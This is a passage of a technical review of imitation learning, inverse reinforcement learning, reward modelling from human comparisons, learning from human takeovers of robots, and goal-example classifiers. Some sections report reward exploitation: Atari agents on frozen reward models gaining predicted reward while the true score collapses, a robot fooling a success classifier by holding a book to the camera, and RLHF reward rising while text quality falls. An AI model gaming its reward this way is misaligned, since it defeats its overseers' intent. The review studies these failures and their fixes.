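Discriminator-actor-critic replaces the learner's fresh trajectories with a replay buffer, which stores steps from every policy so far in training. This cut the practice needed by a factor of 10 on average. An exact version would weight each stored step by how often the current policy takes it relative to how often it appears in the buffer, but Kostrikov and colleagues left these weights out because they are hard to estimate and can vary widely. The discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of old policies. If a step makes up 1 per cent of both the expert's and the current learner's behaviour but 3 per cent of the buffer, the discriminator rates it as more typical of the learner than of the expert, even though both take it equally often.

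The same paper describes a bias caused by the form of the reward. The common choice $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the behaviour came from the expert, is never negative. Suppose the expert reaches a goal in two steps, while a learner goes back once and needs four. With the ideal discriminator for that learner and a discount of 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 and the expert's route 1.78, because the learner collects the reward for the first step twice. A reward that is never positive instead encourages the agent to end the task early. Kostrikov and colleagues let the algorithm learn a reward for the time after a run has ended, instead of fixing it at zero.

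*SQIL* (2019) uses a fixed reward instead of learning one. It assigns 1 to every demonstrated step and 0 to every step the agent takes itself, then trains on both with an ordinary off-policy algorithm. This gives an agent that has drifted away from demonstrated states an incentive to return to them, which cloning does not teach. But because the reward depends on who acted, the agent's own steps still get a reward of 0 even when it has learned to do exactly what the expert did.

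Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson went further and removed the learner's samples from the objective. Their method, ValueDICE, which they present in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019), compares the two distributions with a function $x(s,a)$ that they write as a difference of values:

$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\big[\nu(s',a')\big].$$

The later values cancel in an average over the learner's own run, leaving only the value at the start. The algorithm can calculate the rest from the demonstrations, without an explicit reward or separate reinforcement learning.

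Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, identified three faults in ValueDICE. First, its objective contains the logarithm of an average, and estimating this from small batches introduces bias. If the average is 1 in one batch and 3 in another, the mean of the two logarithms is 0.55, while the logarithm of the mean is 0.69. Second, when demonstrations are scarce, ValueDICE mixes in samples from the replay buffer, which changes the problem it solves. Third, the cancellation depends on an assumption about the sampling distribution that rarely holds in training. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) found that ValueDICE was sensitive to which algorithm had produced the demonstrations and sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy.

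*IQ-Learn* (2021) replaces the reward and the policy with a single function, $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after an action. If $V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, the policy is $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$ and the reward is

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

This removes the inner loop, but it makes the reward a small difference between two large estimates. With $Q = 5$, $V(s') = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward is 1.04. If the network overestimates $V(s')$ by 10%, the reward falls to 0.64.

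The published scores of these methods are now mainly of historical interest. Many come from the simulated walking and running tasks where Spencer and colleagues found that plain behavioural cloning already did well.

### Learning a reward from a fixed dataset

Recent work concentrates on the offline case, where the learner has a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions itself. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that economists had been studying the same probability model under the name dynamic discrete choice. They use it to infer what people value from sequences of decisions, and had already worked out what can be learned from such data.

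Even unlimited recordings of a policy do not fully determine the reward. Under the model, $\log\pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If a driver brakes 80 per cent of the time in some state and coasts 20 per cent, the values of the two actions differ by $\log 4$, or 1.39. Values of 1.39 and 0 would produce the same behaviour as values of 11.39 and 10.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) closes this gap with a normalisation, an added assumption that fixes the level of the reward in each state. The simplest version sets the reward of one "anchor" action in advance. If coasting always has a reward of 0, then

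$$V(s) = -\log\pi(\text{coast}\mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s, \text{coast}\big].$$

A classifier estimates the driver's probability of coasting, and repeated regressions solve for $V$. Together, $V$ and the classifier determine the reward of every other action. The paper gives separate error bounds for the classifier and the regressions, and its method recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier method of this kind.

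However, the reward assumed for the anchor action has to be right. If coasting is worse in the rain than on a dry road, the method shifts the rewards of the other actions to compensate. The estimate is also fragile when the anchor action is rare. If the driver coasts once in 1,000 times and the classifier estimates that it happens once in 100, the first term is wrong by 2.3.

Other methods deal with actions that are missing from the recordings. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) infers the reward without optimising a policy. It builds on conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of missing actions so that overestimates do not make them look like good options. This caution can undervalue a good action that the demonstrator never tried.

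*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) estimates the reward in a single sequence of steps instead of alternating between updating the reward and updating the policy. It needs demonstrations and a second offline dataset from a reference policy, but no new trajectories or learned model of the environment. The researchers tested the recovered reward in a maze and a simulated kitchen by training a new policy on it and running that policy in the original environment. This test is more demanding than comparing the recovered reward's values with those of the original reward.

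Demonstrators are rarely optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses recordings from several imperfect demonstrators. It keeps every reward compatible with all of them, and this set shrinks as demonstrators are added. The paper includes an offline algorithm, tested on a grid world and on fine-tuning a language model.

These methods make better use of the recordings, but they still lack evidence about situations the recordings leave out. An anchor, a pessimistic estimate or a second dataset narrows the range of plausible rewards only as far as its assumptions or coverage allow.

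### Rewards outside the data

The maximum-entropy gradient shows why a fitted reward can be arbitrary in unfamiliar states. Suppose the learner has a separate reward for every state. The gradient for a state is proportional to the difference between how often the demonstrator and the current policy visit it. If neither visits it, the gradient is zero and the reward keeps its initial value. If the reward is a neural network, its output for that state also depends on what the network learned about other states, but nothing checks whether that value is right.

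Optimisation then favours the states whose rewards are overestimated, and a more thorough search finds larger errors. If 100 unvisited options are equally good and their estimated rewards have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking option is overrated by 2.5 on average. With 10,000 options, it is overrated by 3.9 on average.

Training usually alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy, which corrects rewards that are too high. When the policy visits an overrated state more often than the demonstrator does, the gradient lowers that state's reward. This correction stops when engineers freeze the reward and give it to a new agent.

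In the almond-pouring task, the robot succeeded in 84.7 per cent of trials when it continued to learn the reward while practising with the cup in a new position. When Finn and colleagues instead reused a finished reward and optimised a new controller for it, the robot succeeded in 34 per cent. They concluded that the learned reward explained the demonstrations only locally. For the simpler dish task, reusing the reward worked every time.

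### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

A person can help correct the estimated reward by judging what the agent does in the states it reaches. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined demonstrations and comparisons in nine games without showing the agent the score.

The agent first learned to imitate recordings of an expert game tester. An annotator then compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of the agent's play, and a reward model learned to predict the annotator's choices. The agent trained on the predicted reward, and the annotator compared new clips from its latest games. A full run used 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps. The demonstrations stayed in the replay buffer throughout, and an extra penalty kept the value of the expert's actions above that of the alternatives. In most runs, a program with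 access to the true score made the comparisons instead of the annotator.

About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the agent to outperform pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations mattered most in games where random play rarely finds a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone, because every clip showed equally unsuccessful behaviour. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

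In Enduro, a racing game in which the expert averaged only 641 points, the agent did better without the expert's recordings. Ibarz and colleagues also tried adding automatic comparisons in which the expert's clip always beat one from the early agent. These helped in the three games that were hardest to explore but lowered the score in Breakout, where the expert had not used the best strategy of sending the ball behind the wall.

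To test the reward models, the researchers froze one from a successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents never did significantly better than the original ones, even though a finished reward model should have made the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour to which the model gave too much reward.

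In the original runs, such behaviour appeared in the clips as soon as it became common, and the annotator marked it down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. This supports collecting judgements throughout training, but the annotator was a program that never misread a clip. Real people mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of the pairs, and in Pong and Breakout some favoured hitting the ball over scoring. The agent could therefore sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart.

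### When judgements go out of date

Language-model developers often collect comparisons once, before reinforcement learning begins. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning writes two responses to each prompt, annotators choose between them, and a reward model learns from the choices. The responses are on-policy only at the start of reinforcement learning. As training continues, the predicted reward keeps rising while the quality of the text stagnates or falls.

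Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that unlimited comparisons from the original model may not solve the problem. A reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly is most accurate on the kind of text most common in its training data. Suppose the original model's summaries differ mainly in whether they mention the central question. Once the model has learned to mention it every time, other differences decide which summary is better, and the reward model has learned little about them.

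The researchers keep the old comparisons and change how much each one counts. Let $\pi_1$ be the model that wrote the responses and $\pi_i$ the current one. For a preferred response $a_w$ and a rejected one $a_l$ to prompt $s$, the weight is

$$\omega = \frac{\pi_i(a_w\mid s)\,\pi_i(a_l\mid s)}{\pi_1(a_w\mid s)\,\pi_1(a_l\mid s)}.$$

They retrain the reward model with these weights after every 100,000 training samples, without new responses or labels. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, which is normally $\pi_1$. After each retraining, they also replace this reference with the latest policy.

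The weights bring back the problem of long products. Two responses of 106 tokens each, with a ratio of 1.1 per token, have a combined weight of about 600 million. To control the variance, the researchers limited the ratio to at most 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. This made the correction in the main experiments much weaker than the one in the theory. No comparison could count for more than 1.0023 times its normal weight, and a pair whose ratio was one in a billion still counted for about 0.98 times its normal weight.

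The results were nevertheless good. On summaries of Reddit posts, a model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9 per cent of the time after standard training and 73.6 per cent after three corrected stages, averaged over three repetitions. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 64.9 and 79.8 per cent in a single run. Gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 percentage points. A separate experiment tested parts of the method on the 1-billion-parameter model, with one run each:

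| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Standard, with the value estimates reset | 60.0% |
| Standard, with the penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the reference of the penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points that the two-stage method gained. Retraining the reward model adds about 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from chance with only one run. Flattening the weights less also gave no consistent improvement. The theory explains why old comparisons mislead, but the experiments provide only weak evidence that reweighting them fixes the problem.

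All the labels came from other models, and no people took part. In the main experiments, a larger reward model made the choices and judged the results. In a further experiment, GPT-4.1 nano did both, and the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

Ackermann and colleagues note that the method requires the probability that the original model assigned to each response. Developers can calculate this for text that a known model wrote. Answers and corrections written by people have no such known probability, and neither do the movements in guided cost learning, so a learner has to estimate it in order to reweight human behaviour.

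## Learning from takeovers while the agent is acting

A run with a takeover contains both the agent's behaviour and the human's. Most methods for learning from takeovers use who was in control, and when control switched, to decide which steps to keep and how to weight or label them. This avoids estimating how probable the human's actions were.

### Four signals in one run

Suppose a robot arm has to put a pod into a coffee machine and close the lid while a person watches. The robot chooses an action 20 times a second, and one run goes as follows:

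1. In steps 1 to 700, the robot picks up the pod and carries it to the machine.
2. In steps 701 to 740, the pod catches on the rim of its holder and the robot keeps pushing.
3. At step 741, the person takes control. In 50 steps she lifts the pod, straightens it and lowers it into the holder.
4. From step 791 to step 1,050, the robot closes the lid by itself.

The 40 steps before the takeover probably contain a mistake. The moment of the takeover shows when the person stopped trusting the robot to continue. Her 50 steps show how to recover from a situation the robot's own actions led to. She watched the other 960 steps and let the robot go on, which is weak evidence that she approved of them, because she would probably have tolerated a slow or clumsy grasp too.

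### Keeping, discarding and reweighting steps

*HG-DAgger* (2018) lets the human decide who is in control. If $G(s)$ is 1 when she chooses to be and 0 otherwise, the combined policy is

$$\pi(s) = G(s)\,\pi_H(s) + \big(1-G(s)\big)\,\pi_\theta(s).$$

HG-DAgger adds only the human's steps to the training data and clones them, so it keeps 50 of the 1,050 steps in the example. It also learns a threshold for the policy's uncertainty, above which a state counts as unsafe.

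Discarding the robot's steps has a cost, according to Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*. The retrained policy can behave quite differently from the old one and make new mistakes in places where nobody has recorded a recovery. Their method, intervention-weighted regression, therefore clones the robot's steps as well, but gives the two sources equal total weight. If $D_H$ contains the human's steps, $D_R$ the robot's, and $\ell$ is the cloning penalty for one step, the loss is proportional to

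$$\frac{|D_R|}{|D_H|}\sum_{D_H}\ell \;+\; \sum_{D_R}\ell.$$

Ten runs like the one above contain 10,500 steps, 10,000 by the robot and 500 by the human. The factor is $10{,}000/500 = 20$, so each takeover step counts as much as 20 of the robot's. This raises the human's share of the training weight from 4.8 to 50 per cent and lowers the share of the 400 steps spent pushing against the rim from 3.8 to 2 per cent. Without the factor, the policy would learn the mistake almost as strongly as the recovery.

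Mandlekar and colleagues justify the method by treating the human as someone who edits the distribution $q$ of recorded runs. She chooses takeovers that increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log R(\tau)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_{\pi_\theta}\big),$$

where $R$ is the total reward of a run and $p_{\pi_\theta}$ is the distribution of runs under the current policy. The first term favours success and the second favours staying close to what the robot already does. The next policy then clones $q$. Discarding the robot's steps moves the training data away from the current policy and so works against the second term.

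They tested this on two simulated tasks, putting a rod through a ring and loading the coffee machine. One operator provided the data for the first task and three for the second. All the methods that added data received about the same amount of human control.

| Training | Success with the ring | Success with the coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
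| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps, equal weight per step | 74.7% | Not tested |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Intervention-weighted regression still reached 87.3 and 85.6 per cent when applied to the data collected with HG-DAgger, so the improvement came mainly from how the method used the data, not from better takeovers. The absolute figures are optimistic because they use the best saved version of the policy from each training run.

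Intervention-weighted regression still clones the mistakes, though with little weight. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a system that sorts steps into demonstrations, ordinary robot steps, takeovers and the robot steps just before a takeover. It gives takeovers a high weight and the steps just before them a low one. In the example, this would further reduce the influence of the 40 steps of pushing.

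Liu and colleagues report success rates 8 per cent higher in simulation and 27 per cent higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. They also found that keeping only 15 per cent of the data preserved or improved performance, since old runs contain many similar steps. Offline reinforcement learning had trouble with the same data because the human had rescued every run that went wrong, so the recordings contained no failures from which to learn which states are bad.

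### Timing as evidence about value

Another approach is to infer the human's standards from when she intervenes. Expert intervention learning, by Spencer and others, turns the timing into constraints on a value function. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of an action and $B$ the lowest value the human tolerates. With $a_R$ for the robot's action and $a_H$ for the human's, the constraints are:

- $Q(s,a_R) \geq B$ while she lets the robot continue;
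- $Q(s,a_R) < B$ just before she takes over;
- $Q(s,a_H) \geq Q(s,a)$ for every other action $a$ during the takeover.

Training adjusts $Q$ to reduce violations. If $B$ is 0.6 and the current estimate for pushing against the rim is 0.7, that estimate has to fall by more than 0.1. For a slow grasp, an estimate of either 0.65 or 0.95 satisfies the first constraint, so the learner does not have to treat the grasp as the best possible action, whereas cloning would. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that the method works only with a discrete set of actions and that its developers demonstrated it only on driving.

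*RLIF* (2023) uses reinforcement learning and bases the reward on the human's decision to intervene. In the simplest form, the reward is $-1$ at the step where she takes over and 0 at all other steps. An action that always leads to a takeover $k$ steps later then has a value of $-\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the first push against the rim, 40 steps before the takeover, has a value of $-0.45$, while an action 200 steps before the takeover has a value of only $-0.02$.

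Because RLIF does not clone the recovery, the human's corrections do not have to be close to optimal. If she straightens the pod clumsily, the learner can still learn the effects of her movements and search for better ones. But she has to recognise trouble, because the policy learns to avoid takeovers rather than to complete the task. If she never intervened when the robot stalled short of the machine, it would receive no penalty.

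In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık criticises uniform penalties and constraints because they leave out how the human corrected the robot and what she was trying to achieve. Under a uniform penalty, a light touch to prevent a scratch and an emergency grab both give the robot a reward of $-1$.

### HIL-SERL

A learner can use takeovers without relying on their timing if it has a separate measure of success. HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning), from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trains a real robot in four steps:

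1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of a finished task and 1,000 of an unfinished one. A classifier trained on them gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.
2. The operator provides 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over when necessary. Takeover steps go into both the demonstration buffer and a reinforcement-learning buffer, while the robot's own steps go only into the second.
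4. The learner draws half of each training batch from each buffer and updates a value function and a policy. It repeats this while the robot continues to practise.

Storing takeovers twice gives them extra weight. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 2,500 steps of demonstrations and the 500 takeover steps from the coffee example, while the other buffer holds all 10,500 steps. The learner then draws each takeover step 4.5 times as often as each of the robot's own steps, since $10{,}500/3{,}000 + 1 = 4.5$.

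The takeover steps get no label that marks them as good. They receive the same reward from the classifier as any other steps, and the value function learns from

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

The policy moves towards the actions with the highest estimated value, so it can abandon the human's method when it finds a better one.

Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on tasks that included inserting memory cards, assembling a shelf and a car dashboard, fitting a timing belt, and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. It succeeded in all 100 trials of every individual task, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training for most tasks and 6 hours for the timing belt. The imitation baselines had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL. The baseline was plain behavioural cloning on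 two tasks where takeovers were impractical, and HG-DAgger on the other ten. HG-DAgger averaged 54.2 per cent on those ten, with the same number of runs as HIL-SERL and roughly as many takeovers.

Tests on three tasks show when takeovers mattered:

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, or plain cloning for flipping | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
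| Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

HIL-SERL needed takeovers to learn the two assembly tasks, where 200 demonstrations were a poor substitute, but it learned flipping from demonstrations and practice alone. The comparison with HG-DAgger is less informative about takeovers, because HIL-SERL also had a success signal and learned from the robot's own steps. Luo and colleagues did not compare HIL-SERL with intervention-weighted regression or Sirius, which also use the robot's own steps.

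*ReF-HIL* (2026) extends this approach by changing how the value function learns around the human's actions, and compares the result with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five real tasks, including precision assembly and handling deformable objects. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes such systems for using reinforcement learning for the entire task instead of dividing it into stages, and for not explicitly addressing changes in what the cameras see. Both papers present competing methods, so their assessments are not fully independent.

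### RECAP

HIL-SERL trains a separate small network for each task. RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, improves a large vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The paper $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) used RECAP to train a model of the same name on tasks that last several minutes.

Developers first train the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then on demonstrations of the target task. The robot then attempts the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who can take over. People label each run as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the negative of the number of steps left until success, with a large penalty for failed runs.

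The value function then rates the robot's actions by their advantage, which compares the progress over the next 50 steps with what the network had predicted:

$$A = -50 + V(s_{t+50}) - V(s_t).$$

If the predicted remaining time falls from 400 steps to 330, the advantage is $-50 - 330 + 400 = 20$. If it falls only to 380, the advantage is $-30$. The model receives the text "Advantage: positive" as an extra input for actions whose advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the robot's own behaviour counts as positive.

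The model trains on all the data by supervised learning and learns what both kinds of action look like. When it controls the robot, it receives the positive label and so produces the better kind. A bad action is still useful in training because its label tells the model when not to produce it. Each source receives different treatment in the two systems:

| Source | HIL-SERL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
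| Demonstrations of the task | Demonstration buffer only | All positive in the first round |
| Takeovers | Both buffers | Always positive |
| The robot's own steps | Reinforcement-learning buffer only | Positive or negative, according to the value function |
| Source of the reward | Classifier that detects success | Human label for each run, and the time taken |

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes in a factory. They collected 414 runs without takeovers and 429 with them for espresso, and 450 and 287 for varied laundry. On both tasks, the final model completed more than twice as many successful runs per hour as the model trained only on demonstrations of the task, and failed about half as often. Its success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except varied laundry. Box assembly got slower after the first round of practice, but its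 output doubled after the second.

Two other methods trained on the same robot data, AWR (which gives actions with a high advantage more weight) and PPO (a policy-gradient method), did much worse on folding T-shirts and shorts. This supports the labelling scheme but does not show how much takeovers contribute, because the robot had collected all its practice data for that task without them. Its output still rose by 50 per cent in two rounds. By then it was folding almost as fast as the operators, who found it hard to offer useful corrections.

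In another test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The main text presents this as learning without any takeover data, but the appendix lists 658 runs with corrections for the same experiment. The result is therefore weak evidence that the robot can remove a specific mistake without human help. No experiment compares training with and without takeovers on the same task.

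Amin and colleagues acknowledge that labelling every takeover as positive assumes the operator always acts well. They also note that a takeover disrupts the run, that even experts are inconsistent, and that takeovers do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. They think takeovers mainly correct large mistakes and help the robot find behaviour it would not have tried, while practice improves the details.

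### Late, early and missing takeovers

People need time to notice a problem and react. If the operator starts to react only a second after the pod catches, the robot takes 20 bad steps first. A method like Sirius requires choosing how many steps before the takeover to treat as unreliable. A window of ten steps would leave half of the bad steps labelled as acceptable, while a window of 100 would also include 80 steps from before the pod caught. RLIF avoids a sharp boundary because its penalty fades with distance from the takeover, but the discount still determines how far back the penalty extends.

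A nervous operator causes the opposite problem. If she takes over at step 650, while the pod is still moving correctly, Sirius reduces the weight of good steps and RLIF penalises them. The recording doesn't show what the robot would have done next, so it can't be used to correct this. Methods with a separate success signal are less vulnerable. HIL-SERL, for example, does not treat the takeover as evidence of a mistake, and its value function can learn from other runs in which the robot continued safely.

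If the operator stops watching, the absence of a takeover no longer means approval. One response is to have the robot ask for help, which earlier systems did when several networks disagreed about the next action. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) argues that this disagreement may not occur when a human would step in, and that it can fluctuate during training. In its method, the robot learns when to ask from the human's past decisions to intervene, and asks less often as it improves.

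*ARMADA* (2025) detects failures automatically so that one person can oversee several robots. In its developers' comparison, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. ARMADA needed more intervention than Sirius in the first round, partly because it rewinds the robot after a failure, so it had more room to improve. Automatic requests save the operator's attention, but if the operator looks only when alerted, uninterrupted steps show only that the detector raised no alarm and can't be taken as human approval.

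### Rescue and drift

A learner can also overestimate the value of a risky state because a human has always rescued it from there. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly giving long takeovers that finish the task, especially early in training. The recordings then show success from states the robot reached, even though it could not yet have finished the task alone. This makes the value function too optimistic and can make training unstable.

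RECAP can understate a mistake for a similar reason if developers add a rescued run to the data and label it a success. Suppose the value function predicts 310 remaining steps when the pod touches the rim. Fifty steps later, the operator has almost freed it and the prediction is 300. The advantage is $-50 - 300 + 310 = -40$, which reflects the 40-step delay but not the failure that would have followed without her help. RECAP also collects runs that the robot has to finish alone, which can provide evidence of such failures.

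Takeovers also distort measurements of progress. Luo and colleagues note that the success rate recorded during HG-DAgger's training probably overstates what the policy can do, because frequent takeovers turned failures into successes. A fair test runs the final policy without help, as in ReF-HIL's separate evaluations. A drop in takeovers is also weak evidence of progress by itself, since the operator may have become more tolerant.

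A long takeover can also lead the robot into states it would not reach by itself. Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. But very short takeovers can be unusable for policies that choose several actions at once. Wang and Kantor discard any takeover shorter than the sequence of actions their policy predicts. If a policy predicted 20 actions at a time and took 20 actions a second, this rule would discard a half-second correction.

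### Correcting a motion without stopping it

Another reply to drift is to leave the policy running and let the human add to its motion. Compliant Residual DAgger (CR-DAgger, 2025) belongs to this group. A compliant robot gives way when someone pushes it, so the person can correct its path and feel the contact forces while it keeps moving. A residual policy then learns only the correction:

$$a = \pi_{\text{base}}(s) + \pi_{\text{res}}(s).$$

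Suppose the arm is lowering the pod by 5 millimetres per step and the operator presses it 1 millimetre to the left. The residual policy learns the 1-millimetre shift, while the original policy still supplies the descent. The recorded states stay close to the robot's own path because its policy never stops acting. *BlenDAgger* (2026) also avoids a full switch of control by blending the human's actions with the policy's.

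Adding small corrections to the robot's actions suits small errors, but if the robot has picked up the wrong object or is heading for the wrong side of an obstacle, the human needs to replace its plan. Averaging the human's and robot's actions can then make matters worse. In Wang and Kantor's example, the policy steers left around an obstacle while the expert steers right, so an equal mixture of the two goes straight into it. They also object that residual corrections are tiring because the human has to stay close to the robot's behaviour.

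## Learning from examples of the desired end state

A person who takes over from a robot has to know how to do the task, but a person who gives a goal example only needs to recognise or produce the result. For a robot that shelves books, the example could be a photograph of a book standing in its slot on the shelf. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) point out that the person can produce the result in a way the robot cannot copy, such as by using two arms when the robot has one, or can find suitable pictures on the internet.

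### What the picture leaves out

A photograph of a shelf in the desired state does not show the route to the shelf, so the robot has to find one by practising. The photograph may not show side effects either, since the shelf looks the same whether or not the robot knocked over a cup on the way. The robot may also be unable to reach the pictured state. In one simulated test by Eysenbach and colleagues, a robot arm had to reach an object whose size changed from run to run. The arm could never reproduce an example exactly, so it had to learn what the examples had in common.

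A picture also doesn't show how long the result should last. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) lets the designer specify whether the result should hold at every step, at one particular step or at least once. For example, the designer could require a unicycle rider to stay upright at every step and a thrown block to reach its target at least once.

### A classifier as the reward

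In the simplest method, a person collects pictures of successes and failures, and a classifier learns from them to estimate the probability $p(s)$ that state $s$ is a success. The agent then practises with $\log p(s)$ as its reward. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that this reward often rises smoothly as the agent approaches the goal, which makes learning easier.

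However, the classifier is reliable only for pictures like those in its training data. Suppose every failure picture shows the book lying on the table. If the robot holds the book close to the camera so that it appears to fill the slot, the classifier may give this unfamiliar picture a 0.99 probability of success. Reinforcement learning searches for high rewards, so it tends to find such states, just as it found behaviour that frozen reward models overrated. According to Singh and colleagues, avoiding this problem completely would require failure examples from the entire state space.

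A fixed classifier can still work well in a narrower setting, as it did in HIL-SERL. The demonstrations and takeovers there probably helped by keeping the robot near states the classifier was trained on.

### Adding the agent's own states

Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, keeps training the classifier while the agent practises. After each round, the classifier learns to distinguish the goal examples from the states the agent has just visited, so nobody has to collect failures in advance. The policy then trains on the updated reward.

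If half of the training data are goal examples and half are the agent's states, the ideal classifier gives

$$D(s) = \frac{p_{\text{goal}}(s)}{p_{\text{goal}}(s) + p_{\text{agent}}(s)},$$

where $p_{\text{goal}}$ and $p_{\text{agent}}$ are the densities of state $s$ in the two halves. The following values show how the output changes during training:

| State | Density in goal examples | Density in agent's states | Classifier output |
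|---|---|---|---|
| Book in the slot, early in training | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Book held in front of the camera | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Book in the slot, once the agent often succeeds | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Book in the slot, if the agent stays there | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The deceptive pose loses its reward because it appears only among the agent's states. But once the agent reaches the goal, its successful states are also labeled as failures in the training data. Stanford's lecture slides *Conservative Offline RL and Reward Learning* claim that the output for a successful state will still be at least 0.5 if the two halves stay balanced. By the formula, this holds only while the agent's density at that state is no higher than the examples' density. If it is higher, the output falls below 0.5, but even 0.25 is better than the deceptive pose's 0, so the agent has no reason to return to that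 pose. It may, however, start to prefer another successful state that it has visited less often.

Like AIRL, VICE builds the known probability of the agent's action into the classifier, rather than using the classifier's output directly as an estimate of success. The learned model of success can therefore remain informative when the output has fallen to one half.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier, whose failures came from a random policy, and with an agent that received the true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, for the version in which the result should hold at every step:

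| Simulated task | Goal examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking on four legs | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the walking robot made little progress because it started three metres from its goal. VICE outperformed the true reward on two tasks, probably because the true reward gave no guidance until the agent reached the goal region. However, the results for walking with the true reward varied widely. Also, few people would want to supply 10,000 pictures of a finished task.

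### Asking about the likeliest successes

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of examples needed by having the robot occasionally ask a person whether a state it had reached was a success. It asks about the state with the highest estimated probability of success among those reached since the last question. If one state has an estimate of 0.50 and another 0.97, it asks about the second, although the classifier is less certain about the first. It does this because the robot can learn to exploit states that the classifier mistakes for successes, and those states have high estimates.

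If the person confirms the success, the state becomes a goal example, so the examples come to include successes the robot produced as well as the pictures people supplied. If the person rejects it, VICE needs no further change, because it already treats all the agent's states as failures.

The researchers also made VICE practical for real robots by drawing the failures from a replay buffer of old experience. Like discriminator-actor-critic, their method omits the importance weights that would correct for this experience having come from earlier policies. A photograph contains no action, so they sample one from the current policy.

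They trained a robot arm on three tasks using only camera images, with 80 success examples for each task. Training took about 90 minutes for pushing a mug onto a coaster, four hours for draping a cloth over a box and three hours for shelving a book. The table shows success rates over 10 trials:

| Task | Questions | Fixed classifier | Classifier with questions | VICE | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
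| Mug | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
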